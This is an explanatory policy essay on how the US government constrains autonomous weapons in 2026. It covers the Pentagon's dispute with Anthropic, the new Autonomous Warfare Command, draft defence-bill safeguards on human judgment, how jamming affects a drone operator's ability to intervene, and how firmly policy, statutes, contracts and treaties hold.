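The US government began testing its own restraints in January 2026, though it was not at war with a country that could jam its forces as heavily as Russia jams Ukraine's. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

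The law of war does not explicitly require a person to approve each strike. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so a use that violated it would not necessarily be illegal. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore gives up the chance to insist on a stricter rule.

Anthropic was willing to let the military use its Claude models for many purposes, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon wanted to remove those two restrictions from its contract, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then gave the company an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) connects the ultimatum with the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

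In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes the collapse of a $200 million contract and the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and federal judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on First Amendment free-speech grounds, treating the government's actions as retaliation.

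That ruling against retaliation protects a company that publicly disagrees with the Pentagon, unless a higher court overturns it. It does not settle whether the military may use autonomous weapons, and it does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon can still turn to suppliers that set fewer conditions.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. By its published account, it accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes with some restrictions, including that the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said the contract refers to the rules in force at the time of the agreement, so relaxing the Pentagon's directive later would not weaken the restriction. But the 2023 directive does not require a human to approve each strike, so it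 is unclear what the restriction would prevent once a weapon has passed the Pentagon's senior reviews.

The dispute bears only indirectly on jammed drones. A small attack drone uses compact software to recognise and follow objects, and could not carry a model the size of Claude. Large models are more likely to help people plan attacks, coordinate groups of drones or write the software the drones use. A restriction in Anthropic's contract could limit those uses, but it would not apply to a drone maker that trained its own recognition software.

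### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. He wants it to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces and to have some of the powers of a military service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An officer of four-star rank, the highest now in use, will lead it. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

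A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which is due to start work by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set deadlines of 31 December for discussing the command's powers with Congress and 7 January for nominating its commander. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Funding may be harder to replace than legislation. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds are supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

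The command has less to do with weapons that choose targets than its name suggests. It will also handle unmanned systems that people steer by remote control, and creating it does not change the rules on human judgment. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and adapt them in combat. The mission statement quoted in the memo does not mention human judgment.

Rapid development could still make those rules harder to follow. Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to change equipment in rapid cycles, with more decisions and money close to front-line units. If engineers update a drone's tracker every few weeks to cope with new jamming, officials will have to repeat the senior reviews much faster, decide that most updates are too minor to need them, or grant more waivers. Faster testing could also improve safety by finding faults sooner, provided someone tests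 the drones with their communications links cut.

Hegseth has also brought suppliers into long-term planning. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, will help direct a separate project on the future of warfare with Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Luckey knows the technology well, but his company makes money when the military buys more autonomous weapons.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

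Congress could make the Pentagon's promises harder to change by writing them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft encourages the Pentagon to make more use of autonomous weapons, but would also require it to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

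The second phrase appears in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Senator Mark Kelly. A commander can be responsible for an attack without being able to stop it, so the phrase adds little control over a jammed drone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially a ban on applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The ban's scope would still depend on what the Pentagon considers appropriate.

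The committee was more specific about design. According to Liang, it would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and enough data for operators to monitor the weapon. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

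These provisions would fill gaps in the Pentagon's directive, which does not require a public or even a central record of mistakes. But a repository can include only incidents that somebody notices. If a jammed drone follows the wrong lorry and explodes out of sight, the unit that launched it may record only a lost drone. The committee also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

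Most of the committee's text follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026), whose wording on limits differs from the Pentagon's. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that is *unable* to complete an attack within its limits of time and area must stop or get further input. The bill applies this duty to a weapon that is not *designed* to stay within those limits. If spoofed navigation carried a drone outside the area it was designed to stay in, the directive would require it to stop or get further input, but the bill, read literally, might not. The drafters may have meant the same thing as the directive, and could fix the problem by restoring the word "unable".

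Some experts doubt the provisions would be enough. Tsotniashvili, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), calls them a step forward but wants more detail to make human oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, says developers' decisions matter more as systems become more autonomous. For example, developers decide which behaviours a drone can be set to follow when jamming cuts its link to the operator.

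The House took a lighter approach in its version, which told the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a further demand for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force. Such guidelines could help with mistakes that people make before launch, like the one behind the school strike in Minab. A rule on autonomous weapons would not cover those mistakes.

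On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated compromise between the two texts of the bill. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which cover procurement and research, include "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels and a plan for autonomous reconnaissance formations. No section heading in either title mentions human judgment or a way to intervene in an attack.

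That does not show that negotiators dropped the Senate's safeguards. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* had put AI incident reporting and the autonomy policy update in Title XV, much later in the bill. The research title contains a "test and evaluation repository", but in the House's draft this was a list of places and equipment for testing weapons, not a record of incidents. The June safeguards do not bind the Pentagon unless Congress enacts them.

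### Can a duty to allow intervention be met without a link?

The June requirements assume that a weapon and its operator can communicate. Some can still work after the link fails, and others can't.

| Requirement | What a jammed drone can do |
|---|---|
| Supervision by an operator | Nothing, until contact returns |
| A way to intervene or end the attack | End the attack itself, if someone has set it to |
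| Fail-safes that allow manual control | Stop or turn back, but not hand over control |
| Data for monitoring | Store the data, but not send it |
| Records of how it selected the target | Keep them on board, where the explosion will probably destroy them |

Whether a drone that continues its attack breaks these rules depends on what they apply to. If they apply only to the design, a drone with a working "cancel" button complies, even if jamming makes the button useless. If they apply throughout every attack, the drone must break off as soon as nobody can reach it. In the earlier rocket-launcher example, the drone could hit the launcher with the tractor beside it under the first reading but not under the second.

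The stricter reading would make the promise much easier to understand, but it would also rule out many older weapons, including the Harpy and anti-ship missiles that cannot receive a message after launch. Congress would have to exempt such weapons or limit the requirement to particular settings, such as attacks on land near civilians. A weapon keeping radio silence could still comply if it had a receiver.

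An automatic stop comes closest to meeting the duty when the communications link is cut. It carries out a person's earlier decision that the attack should not continue unless someone can intervene. But it also lets the enemy stop the attack by jamming the link, so a commander under pressure will be tempted to disable the automatic stop.

### How firmly do policy, law, contracts and treaties hold?

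| Form of promise | Who can change it | What makes it hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The Pentagon or the president | Internal reviews and discipline | The people it restrains can rewrite it |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's agreement | Control of money, hearings and reporting duties | It may copy vague wording or allow waivers |
| Contract | The government and the supplier | The supplier can refuse or go to court | The government can choose another supplier |
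| Treaty | The states that join it, and any of them can leave | Other states' reactions, and fear that the enemy will respond in kind | Violations are hard to prove |

Policy is the easiest to change. The White House has already ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, without needing a vote in Congress. Policy can still work well day to day, because officers follow it and can lose their jobs for ignoring it, but it offers the least protection against a defence secretary who wants a different rule.

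A statute survives a change of defence secretary or president, but it preserves only the rules written into it. Last year's defence law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers for autonomous weapons but does not forbid the waivers, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without defining it would likewise preserve the phrase but leave it vague.

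Contracts can be more precise, because a company can name the uses it refuses, and they can restrain the government before a weapon exists. But even after Anthropic won in court, the Pentagon did not need its agreement to use other companies' models. A contractual limit would be much more effective if every capable supplier insisted on it, and the "any lawful use" order was designed to prevent that.

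A treaty is the hardest promise to leave legally. A state that withdraws from the CCW normally remains bound for another year or, if it is at war when that year ends, until the fighting ends. A new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would presumably work the same way, but the talks in Geneva have not produced one. The London Protocol had no expiry date, but the US Navy stopped following it on the first day of its war with Japan.
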